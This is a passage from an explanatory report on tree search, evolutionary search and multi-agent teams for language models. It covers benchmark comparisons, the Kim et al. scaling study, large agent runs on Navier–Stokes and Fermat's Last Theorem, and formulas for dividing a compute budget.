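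*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). At every node, the search can either generate a new answer or follow an existing child. The software keeps a probability distribution over the score each option is likely to produce. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws one random number from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw.

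For example, suppose refinements of an existing answer score about 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while fresh answers average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both distributions are normal, the fresh answer gets the higher draw about 17% of the time, so the search starts again about once in six steps and otherwise refines the existing answer. If refinements stop scoring well, their distribution shifts down and the search starts again more often. One version of AB-MCTS estimates how promising a new answer is from how much its existing siblings differ, so it widens the tree more readily where answers vary a lot.

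Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a standard tree search limited to five children per node. On programming-contest problems, GPT-4o did better with AB-MCTS for most budgets up to 128 model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal for small budgets, and AB-MCTS did better only after 64 calls. At the largest budget, one version of AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling on all three machine learning competitions tested, while another finished slightly behind repeated sampling on one.

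This comparison is fairer than the one for SWE-Search because every method got the same number of calls, but compute was still not quite equal. A call that refines an earlier answer includes that answer and its feedback, so it processes more tokens than a call that starts from the original question. The method also requires a reliable score for every answer, which contest problems provide through public tests.

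### Searching over whole programs

Machine learning engineering suits tree search well because a script either runs or fails, and its accuracy on held-out data gives a score. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches a tree whose nodes are complete Python scripts. Its selection rule is much simpler than UCT. The agent first drafts a set number of different solutions. It then repairs a broken script if one has repair attempts left, and otherwise improves the best working script. Each improvement makes a single change, such as a different optimizer, to isolate that change's effect on the score. The model reads a summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which keeps the prompt short.

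OpenAI's MLE-bench measures how often an agent would have won a medal against the human entrants in 75 Kaggle data science competitions. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of them, while two agents without its tree search won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview raised AIDE's rate to 16.9%. The better model therefore roughly doubled the medal rate, as did switching to AIDE from the stronger of the other two agents.

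Newer agents win medals in MLE-bench competitions much more often than AIDE, according to rates listed in *MARS* (2026). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIDE won medals in 15.6% of competitions and Famou-Agent in 33.3%. With a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, AIDE won medals in 17.8% and Leeroo in 40.0%. The AIDE figures come from the MARS team's own runs and the others from the public leaderboard, so differences in hardware or running time may explain part of the gap. The MARS agent uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search that takes the remaining budget into account, and it keeps a memory of lessons from comparing branches.

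Evolutionary search, which is closely related to tree search, maintains a population of programs, has a model write altered versions of the better ones, and uses the programs' scores to decide which to keep. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has several separate populations and preserves good programs of different kinds within each, so that one early success does not displace all the alternatives. Because the method needs only an automatic way to score programs, it suits scientific and mathematical code as well as machine learning.

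Such results make it hard to tell whether the search rule or the rest of the scaffold is responsible, because most agents come with their own editing tools and prompts. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the two. It gave six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments each on 18 machine learning research tasks, and ran everything three times. The agents kept their own prompts, memory and search rules.

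The AI Scientist v2, which uses a four-stage tree search and keeps a written journal, came first with an average improvement of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric. Autoresearch, which keeps any change that improves the result and discards the rest, scored 0.192. AIDE and OpenEvolve, an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve, ranked in the middle. AIRA, which uses UCT, came last.

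A greedy rule like Autoresearch's did well on tasks where many small changes helped, but stalled where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and opens several branches once progress stops. It beat all six other agents, although they developed the idea on the same tasks and describe the support for it as preliminary. The budget limited the number of experiments, so agents could use different numbers of tokens on each one, but token use was not significantly associated with the final results.

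According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), a 2025 study also found that replacing AIDE's selection rule with Monte Carlo tree search or evolutionary search helped only marginally as long as AIDE's operators (its instructions for drafting, repairing and improving a script) stayed the same. If the model keeps generating the same kinds of change, a better rule for choosing which script to change can do little to improve the results.

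### Where search breaks down

The first weak point is the scoring of partial work. In SWE-Search, the judge at first gave low scores when the agent was looking for relevant files, even if it found the right ones, because nothing had been fixed yet. The researchers had to write separate scoring instructions for searching, planning and editing. Even when the finished repairs included a correct one, the judge's scores identified it only 73% of the time, and the final debate raised this to 84%. Scoring errors do more damage in tree search than in best-of-N because a bad early score can prevent the correct repair from being written.

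Scores that look accurate can also mislead, because keeping the best of many scripts favors those that were lucky on the validation data, much as best-of-N favors overrated answers. *ScienceFlow* notes that the resulting gap between validation and test results can misdirect the search. The error compounds in a tree because later scripts build on the lucky one.

Tree search also needs a way to return to earlier states. For pure text, the software only has to give the model the earlier text again. Code projects need stored copies of the files, and sometimes of databases and running programs too. An agent that has sent an email or made a payment can't return to the state before it acted. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as a limitation of LATS. An alternative is to search over the model's predictions of what each action would do, but the search is then only as reliable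 as those predictions.

Near-duplicate branches waste compute without causing a visible error. If a model's five proposals at each step amount to only two distinct ideas, a tree three levels deep generates 125 endings but at most 8 different ones. The SWE-Search agent often repeated almost the same action when it returned to an earlier state, unless it received written feedback on its last try. But Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search*, attribute the plateau in their results to models producing a limited number of unique solutions even with feedback.

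It is less clear how much diversity a search needs. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents exploring more diverse solutions improved more. In the 2026 version, the number of distinct kinds of solution was not significantly associated with final results, and the better agents moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions. Different branches may help only if some of them lead to better solutions.

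DeepSeek reported the best-known failure of the method in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. The company's researchers split answers into marked steps and used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a learned value model, to find good ones. They then trained both the answering model and the value model on what the search found, and repeated the process. Text allows far more continuations than a chess position allows moves, so they capped the number of extensions per node, and the search tended to get stuck on locally best solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge individual steps well enough to drive further improvement.

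This is mainly a result about training, though readers sometimes take it as evidence that tree search does not work for language models. According to the same paper, tree search can improve answers at inference when a pretrained value model guides it. Both difficulties are also smaller when each node is a whole program, because running the program gives a score that does not have to be learned, and adaptive branching removes the fixed cap on extensions. The result is more relevant to systems that search over short steps of open-ended reasoning, guided only by a learned score. In that setting, the SWE-Search and crossword experiments had similar trouble judging unfinished work.

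### Letting a model direct the search

All of these systems decide what to try next using a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. In 2026, several groups instead had a language model make that decision after reading the results so far. The directing model leaves all the solving to fresh copies of a model, much as a lead agent delegates to workers in a team of agents.

In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), the directing model can only request another independent attempt or stop and write the final answer. The paper points out that this is not tree search, since no attempt builds on another. On HLE-Verified, an audited version of the expert-written question set Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 48% of the questions correctly in one attempt and 56% with ATLAS. Always making eight attempts and then having a model choose among them gave 58%, but cost $3.71 per question, compared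 with $1.59 for ATLAS. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, ATLAS scored 82.3%, compared with 81.1% for the eight attempts, at about a third of the cost.

The main benefit is therefore knowing when to stop. An operator could buy three or four plain attempts and a selection call for the price of ATLAS on HLE-Verified, which would be a more demanding baseline. Qin and colleagues got better results by letting the directing model write an instruction for each new attempt, for instance to settle a point earlier attempts disagreed on. This raised accuracy to 60% on HLE-Verified and 89.1% on LiveCodeBench, and cost slightly less than the basic version.

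In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), the directing model can take three actions. It can request a new attempt using an approach it describes, have a worker compare several existing solutions and write a better one, or propose a final answer, which another worker then tries to refute. A refutation adds a rival answer, and the work continues. Because a comparison can merge several branches into one, the record of solutions is not strictly a tree.

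On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, ODSA improved accuracy by 4.7 to 18.0 points over a single attempt, but it cost 11 to 22 times as much. It is therefore more useful to compare it with other methods that cost the same. The table gives averages over three runs. For a given model, every method except the single attempt cost about the same per question. "Sample and combine" makes independent attempts, then uses one call to read them all and write a new answer.

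| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Best-of-N with a model judge | 37.3% | 53.3% | 74.7% |
| Sample and combine | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |

ODSA clearly beat the majority vote on two of the three models, but its lead mostly disappears against the better uses of plain sampling. It tied with sample-and-combine on Gemma, finished behind two simpler methods on GPT-OSS, and was 0.6 points ahead of best-of-N on DeepSeek. Each run had 50 questions, so a single question is worth two points. Best-of-N scored low on Gemma mostly because the judge often answered in prose and the software took the first number it found as the choice.

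Sample-and-combine achieved about nine-tenths of ODSA's gain over a single attempt, averaged over the three models. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a model read several attempts together, which requires no search. ODSA was more consistent than the other methods across models and tasks, and on LiveCodeBench with Gemma it scored 95.3%, against 90.0% for sample-and-combine at a similar cost.

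Meng and Zhang also removed the instructions that tell each new attempt which approach to take, so the directing model controlled only how many attempts to make and what to do with them. Accuracy did not change on Gemma, fell by 3.3 points on DeepSeek, and rose by 7.3 points on GPT-OSS to 57.3%, higher than any result for that model in the table. Whether directing the search helps or hurts seems to depend on the directing model.

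## Teams of agents that divide a task

The directing models in ATLAS and ODSA give every worker the whole question. A team can instead divide the task so that each worker does only one part. The team can then take on jobs that are too long for a single run, but the parts have to be combined, and parts that are correct on their own may not fit together.

### One task from start to finish

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lead agent divided up the kind of question an investor might ask about how a proposed merger would affect a company's debt and profits. The lead agent had one worker cover news and regulation, another read the companies' official filings, and a third assess the effect on operations.

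The lead writes an instruction for each worker. A good instruction states the question, the period it covers, the sources to use and the form the answer should take. The worker usually starts with only this instruction, not the lead's conversation with the investor. If the investor said earlier that debt due next year matters most, the worker reading the filings will have this information only if the lead includes it in the instruction.

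Each worker then runs its own loop of actions with its own context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. If the three workers each read 150,000 tokens of documents and return a 1,000-token summary, the lead reads 3,000 tokens instead of 450,000. That leaves the lead plenty of room to reason, and the worker reading the filings has no news stories in its window. The workers also run at the same time, so the investor waits only for the slowest one.

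But the summaries leave out more than 99% of what the workers read, so they may omit a detail that looks minor to a worker but matters to the lead. Suppose one worker takes profits from a financial year that ended in June, another takes debt from a December balance sheet, and neither mentions the date. Both figures are right, but the lead will calculate a misleading ratio of debt to profit from them. To find the mistake, the lead has to open the documents or ask a worker to check, which uses up some of the tokens that delegation saved.

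Finally, the lead resolves contradictions, looks for gaps and writes one answer. This step is often harder in programming. Two workers may edit the same file, or one may rename a function that another worker's new code calls. Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, lets each agent work on its own copy and flags overlapping edits when the copies merge. It doesn't detect incompatible changes in different files, so the team also needs tests that run on the combined program.

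### Other ways to organize a team

In the simplest kind of team, the agents never communicate and a final step combines their outputs. This is close to repeated sampling. One agent's mistake can't spread to the others, but the agents also can't correct each other or detect duplicated work.

Agents can also work as peers, exchanging messages without a lead. Three agents form 3 pairs, 10 form 45, and 1,000 form almost 500,000, so direct conversation between every pair soon becomes impractical. A large team can instead use a shared log or database, where agents claim tasks and post their findings. Each agent then writes a finding only once, but may have to search thousands of entries for the ones relevant to its own work. Hybrid teams have a lead and also let the workers talk to each other.

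### Anthropic's research system

In 2025, Anthropic built a well-known lead-and-worker system to answer questions that require a lot of searching. Claude Opus 4 led the team and copies of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did the searches. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

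A single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. As with SWE-Search, the gain therefore reflects both the method and the use of more tokens.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* recommends teams of agents for valuable tasks that split into many parallel parts, involve more information than fits in one context window, or require many complex tools. It describes teams as a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or when the parts depend heavily on one another. Most programming was a poor fit at the time because it had fewer parts that could run in parallel.

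Later programming projects had mixed results. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that 16 agents sharing one codebase wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor worked on a single project at once and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's flagship project was a web browser built from scratch. Lin later called it a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

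### A controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google and MIT, studied when a team of agents beats a single agent. They compared a single agent with four types of team: independent agents, peers, a lead with workers, and a hybrid. Their nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran all nine models on four benchmarks and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts. Each team had three agents, plus a lead if the design included one.

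The table shows how two of the team types compared with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Lead and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
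| WorkBench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Teams of peers did better than teams with a lead and workers on the web tasks (+9.2%) and the office tasks (+5.6%), but lost 41.5% on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

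Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. On financial questions, a single agent searched sources one at a time without getting far into any of them, while the workers covered several at once. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved six blocks into place and crafted it. A team with a lead had one worker research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third worker did anything necessary. Each move in PlanCraft also changes the inventory that later moves depend on, so hardly anything can run in parallel.

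Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They also conclude that tasks with many tools are harder for teams, because coordination takes up capacity the agents need for the tools, and that errors spread more when no lead agent checks the workers' results.

### How well the conclusions hold up

These conclusions rest largely on a regression that predicts success rates from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score on the same benchmark, and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). The full equation has 20 parameters, but a version with only four, covering the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached an R² of 0.360. The measures of coordination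 therefore added very little to the prediction.

The regression was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores. It identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, on benchmarks that had been used to fit it. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best. Some kind of team still beat the single agent each time, by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with the two Gemini 3 models.

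The 45% threshold is very uncertain. In the regression, each standard deviation increase in a single agent's score lowers the estimated benefit of adding agents by 0.236 units. At an average single-agent score, that benefit is 0.040, so it reaches zero 0.17 standard deviations above the average (0.040/0.236), which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

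The 0.236 is also uncertain. It is statistically significant if all 260 configurations are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Adjusting for this raises the p-value to 0.105 and makes the finding about tools no longer significant. Kim and colleagues still call diminishing returns their most robust result, because the single agent's score remains significant as a separate term. But that term has a positive coefficient and mainly reflects that a team tends to do well where one agent does well.

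The threshold agreed with the outcome in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, but each pairing used only 20 tasks. With so few tasks, luck can produce the same pattern, because a lucky single-agent score raises the baseline and makes the team's gain look smaller. The benchmark averages also include exceptions to the threshold. In WorkBench, a team of peers improved on a single-agent success rate of 62.9%, and in Terminal-Bench, a lead agent with workers did worse than a single agent that solved only 34.4% of tasks. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures for teammates to fix, so teams plausibly help less as the single agent improves, but the study does not establish the success rate at which a team starts to do harm.

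The study estimates that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peers 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times, and a lead with workers 4.4 times. The researchers derived these figures from the tokens in the records of the runs, as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by wrong answers instead, the study puts the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents, for example, failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%.

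In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant even after adjusting for the similarity of results within a benchmark (p = 0.03). But the study uses only one value of error amplification for each of the five architectures, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from the effects of other differences between them.

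The small token budgets limit what the experiment can show about current teams. Trials averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens, or roughly 1,600 for each agent in a team of three, so a few messages could use up much of an agent's budget. Agents in the largest recent runs have written millions of tokens each. The coordination overhead that severely hurt performance in PlanCraft might be minor in runs of that length, though longer runs also give agents more time to lose track of each other's work.

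It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues describe them as equal, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 iterations, a team of three peers 27 in total, and a team of three workers under a lead up to 45. The paper's figures for success per thousand tokens imply that the team with a lead used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. The extra compute may therefore explain part of the gain on financial analysis, but the losses on PlanCraft occurred despite it.

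Independent agents had different limitations. They averaged fewer than four turns each, compared with about seven for a single agent, and the final step joined their outputs without a vote or a check. Best-of-N has neither limitation, so the 70% loss is not evidence against it.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Annotators classified failures fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

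Failures from all three groups could occur in the merger example. A lead that gives two workers overlapping questions has specified the work badly. Workers that use different dates without telling each other are misaligned. If the lead combines their figures without checking the dates, verification has failed. A more capable model might make each mistake less often, but it still can't use a fact that the other agents haven't passed on.

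Kim and colleagues built on this classification to count errors in their own runs. The rate at which single agents omitted facts they had already established was 16% to 25%, depending on the setting, compared with 24% for independent agents and 8% for teams with a lead. With a lead, the rate of logical contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9%. These counts are more direct evidence for central checking than the 17.2 and 4.4 figures.

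More communication did not always help. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in teams with a lead, 3.2% in teams of peers and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Agents in hybrid teams had to reconcile the lead's instructions with messages from other workers.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

Recent research runs have used far larger teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organized the work.

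The agents ran on an unreleased model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages to other agents in their group. Staff assigned some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. This avoided committing the whole team to one answer, but it meant that some groups were trying to prove the wrong one.

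OpenAI also gave agents several easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to take different approaches. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas, then put those ideas into new prompts. During the run, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

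A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents spent far more tokens on their own work than on talking to each other. The total averages about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents, though it also includes work by other groups.

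People did some of the work of a lead agent in this run. They chose which problem to pursue, reassigned agents, and arranged for ideas to pass between groups. The agents also built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to combine infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a flow that breaks down. Their method left the outside force too irregular for the prize problem, and the agents found a way to keep the force smooth.

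OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumors of related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from that work, but the company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released.

OpenAI reports no attempt at the same problem with fewer agents, so its account doesn't show how many were necessary. The model, the prompts and the number of agents all changed during the run, so it is also hard to tell which change mattered most. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta that the run's computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems in the effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

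### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic gave teams of agents the task of translating a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Lean checks every step of a proof, including the many that a human author would skip.

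According to Anthropic, the agents in the first attempts soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group, describes the platform's central feature as a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by their proofs. An agent can split a difficult statement into smaller ones, search for existing results, and see which statements still need proofs. Each statement and proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same file.

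In August 2026, dozens of agents used this platform to finish the proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The final proof used 29,511 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic repeated the project with a much larger team and a newer model (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

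The large team used a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent also had its own Git branch, a command line, a file editor, and Lean with its main library of proofs. An automatic grader checked the proofs that agents submitted to the main branch. No researcher steered the run, but the software reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it each time to continue.

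| | August 2026 run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Shared database and Git |
| Starting material | The theorem to prove and a public library | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |
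| Human direction during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | None |

The larger team finished about nine times sooner, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The larger team also started with a better model, 47 lemmas from the first run, and 59 intermediate milestones in addition to the theorem itself. Choosing good milestones is a large part of dividing up such a proof, so some of that work was done before the team started. The experiment does show that a recent model can coordinate 1,000 agents with general-purpose tools on a task that earlier teams had failed at without a specialized platform.

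The larger run was also cheap compared with the Navier–Stokes effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 2 billion would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text that the agents read.

### Why formal proof suits teams

A statement in Lean is exact, so an agent can use another agent's theorem, and the lead can combine the workers' results, without reading the proofs. In the merger example, a short summary could hide a difference in dates, but a Lean theorem has to include every condition that its proof relies on. Lean rejects any later proof that uses the theorem without meeting those conditions.

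Lean also lets an agent mark an unproved lemma with a placeholder and continue as if it were true. Once the team has agreed on a lemma's statement, one agent can prove it while others use it. Agents can then write even a long chain of dependent theorems largely in parallel. This isn't possible in PlanCraft, where an agent can't use an item that another agent has not yet crafted.

Because Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, a team can let hundreds of agents try difficult lemmas and keep the proofs that pass. If an agent fails, the rest of the project is unaffected and another agent can try the same lemma. Financial analysis is also easy to divide among agents, but the lead agent has no comparable way to check a worker's conclusions.

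These advantages help less in the search for a new proof. Until someone has outlined the argument, there are no lemmas to hand out, so the most natural division is to have different groups try different approaches. OpenAI's groups started this way on Navier–Stokes, and the full Lean proof came only after the agents had found the argument.

Even in formalization, Lean can't check whether the team has chosen useful statements. An agent may spend days on a false lemma, or prove a true one that doesn't help with the theorem. In the August run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a major theorem that the project expected to take months, then found a shortcut for the one case that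 Fermat's Last Theorem needed.

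## How to divide a fixed budget, and what the gains cost

The Navier–Stokes and Fermat runs show what large teams can achieve, but not whether the same money would have achieved more spent another way. An operator with money left can let an agent run longer, pay for another attempt, enlarge a team, or switch to a stronger model. The best choice is the one that improves the result most per extra dollar.

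This marginal return usually shrinks as spending grows. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, describes two common patterns. On a log-linear curve, the hundredth dollar adds about a tenth as much as the tenth dollar. Under a power law, every 1% increase in spending raises the result by the same percentage. Some tasks follow neither pattern.

METR also discusses scores that subtract the cost from the value of the result. Under such a score, an operator should stop spending when another dollar would add less than a dollar of value. Suppose a system gains ten points for each tenfold increase in spending, and each point is worth $1 to the operator. After the operator has spent C dollars on a task, one more dollar buys about 4.34/C points. The operator should therefore stop at about $4.34 per task, or at $43 if a point is worth $10.

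### The expected best of several attempts

Coverage counts each attempt as right or wrong, but many tasks have graded results, such as the speed of a program. When best-of-N has a reliable scorer for such a task, the value of extra attempts depends on how much the scores vary. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple formula to compare ways of allocating a fixed number of agents.

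Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of N scores is μ plus σ times the largest of N such draws, so the expected best is

μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is the average value of that largest draw. All N draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability for a single draw. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging over it gives

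a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily. It gives 0 for one attempt, 0.564 for two, 1.539 for ten, 2.508 for a hundred and 2.746 for two hundred. The first nine extra attempts therefore add about one and a half standard deviations, and the next 90 add about one more. For very large N, a_N is close to √(2 ln N), but for a hundred attempts this shortcut gives 3.03, which is too high.

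A team can count as a single attempt. With a budget of B agents in teams of size k, the operator gets B/k attempts, and the expected best is

μ_k + σ_k·a_(B/k),

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of scores for a team of that size. Single agents (k = 1) give the most attempts, but their average score is low. If all the agents form one team (k = B), there is only one attempt, and a_1 is zero. The team then gains nothing from variation and has to rely on a high average. Several small teams can have both a fairly high average and several chances at a lucky result. Wang and colleagues call these parallel agent teams.

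### A hundred agents, alone or in teams

The experiments covered 12 tasks and mostly used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Agents worked for 12 hours on every task except one, which lasted six. Each team member attempted the whole task and could post what it had tried, and how it scored, on a shared forum. Nobody assigned work, and the team's score was that of its best submission.

In one task, agents build a model that classifies the nodes of a network, and a hidden evaluator scores the model out of 100. The table applies the formula to a budget of 100 agents.

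| | Attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | a_N | Predicted best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 100 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 2.508 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Teams of ten | 10 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 1.539 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The predicted gain from teams is 12.7%, and the measured gain was about 17%. Choosing the best attempt adds 29.6 points for the single agents and only 13.1 for the teams, but the teams start 26.9 points higher. The teams would have outscored the single agents, according to the formula, with any average above 68.6.

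With a larger budget, attempts that use more agents need a smaller advantage to be worthwhile. If ten-agent and single-agent attempts have the same standard deviation, the ten-agent attempts need an average 1.30 standard deviations higher to do equally well with a budget of 20 agents, 0.97 higher with 100 agents and 0.73 higher with 1,000. The required advantage shrinks because extra single-agent attempts add little once there have already been many.

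The next table gives the gain of ten teams over 100 single agents on all 12 tasks.

| Task | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a Lean proof | +188% | +223% |
| Speeding up part of a language model on a GPU | +40% | +1% |
| Speeding up an image network on a GPU | +32% | +13% |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | +22% | +10% |
| Classifying nodes of a network | +17% | +13% |
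| Exploiting a browser vulnerability | +17% | +21% |
| Balancing work among GPUs | +9% | +6% |
| Mapping underground structure from gravity data | +5% | −1% |
| Designing a stiff beam | +2% | −17% |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | +1% | −28% |
| Choosing which data to label | −2% | −16% |
| Fitting text generation into one GPU program | −8% | −7% |

The average gain is 27%, but the Lean task accounts for more than half of it, and the average without it is 12%. The median is 13%. With a budget of ten agents, one team beat the best of ten single agents by 10% on average, or by about 3% without the Lean task. Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so the result for ten teams depends heavily on the best one or two runs.

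The formula predicts the correct sign on nine of the 12 tasks, and all three errors underestimate the teams. The scores on these tasks are far from normally distributed. On the advertising task, some agents failed badly, which raised the standard deviation to 17.9 around a mean of 62.0. The formula therefore predicts a best score of 106.9 from 100 agents, although the maximum possible is 100 and the best agent scored 77.3. Variation raises the best score only if it includes unusually good results, so a forecast would need to fit the top of the distribution.

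Wang and colleagues also tried larger teams on four tasks. On every task, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100, by 8% to 30%, and the average score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. A likely cause is that agents copy each other. In one team of nine, six agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it can stop a large team from exploring alternatives.

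The evidence on large teams is thin, with at most two runs of 100 agents on each task. The large teams' forum index also showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, which may have made older findings harder to find. Ten agents is not always the best team size. Two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100 on the network task, and teams of three to five did better on some other tasks at smaller budgets.

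### A longer run or a stronger model

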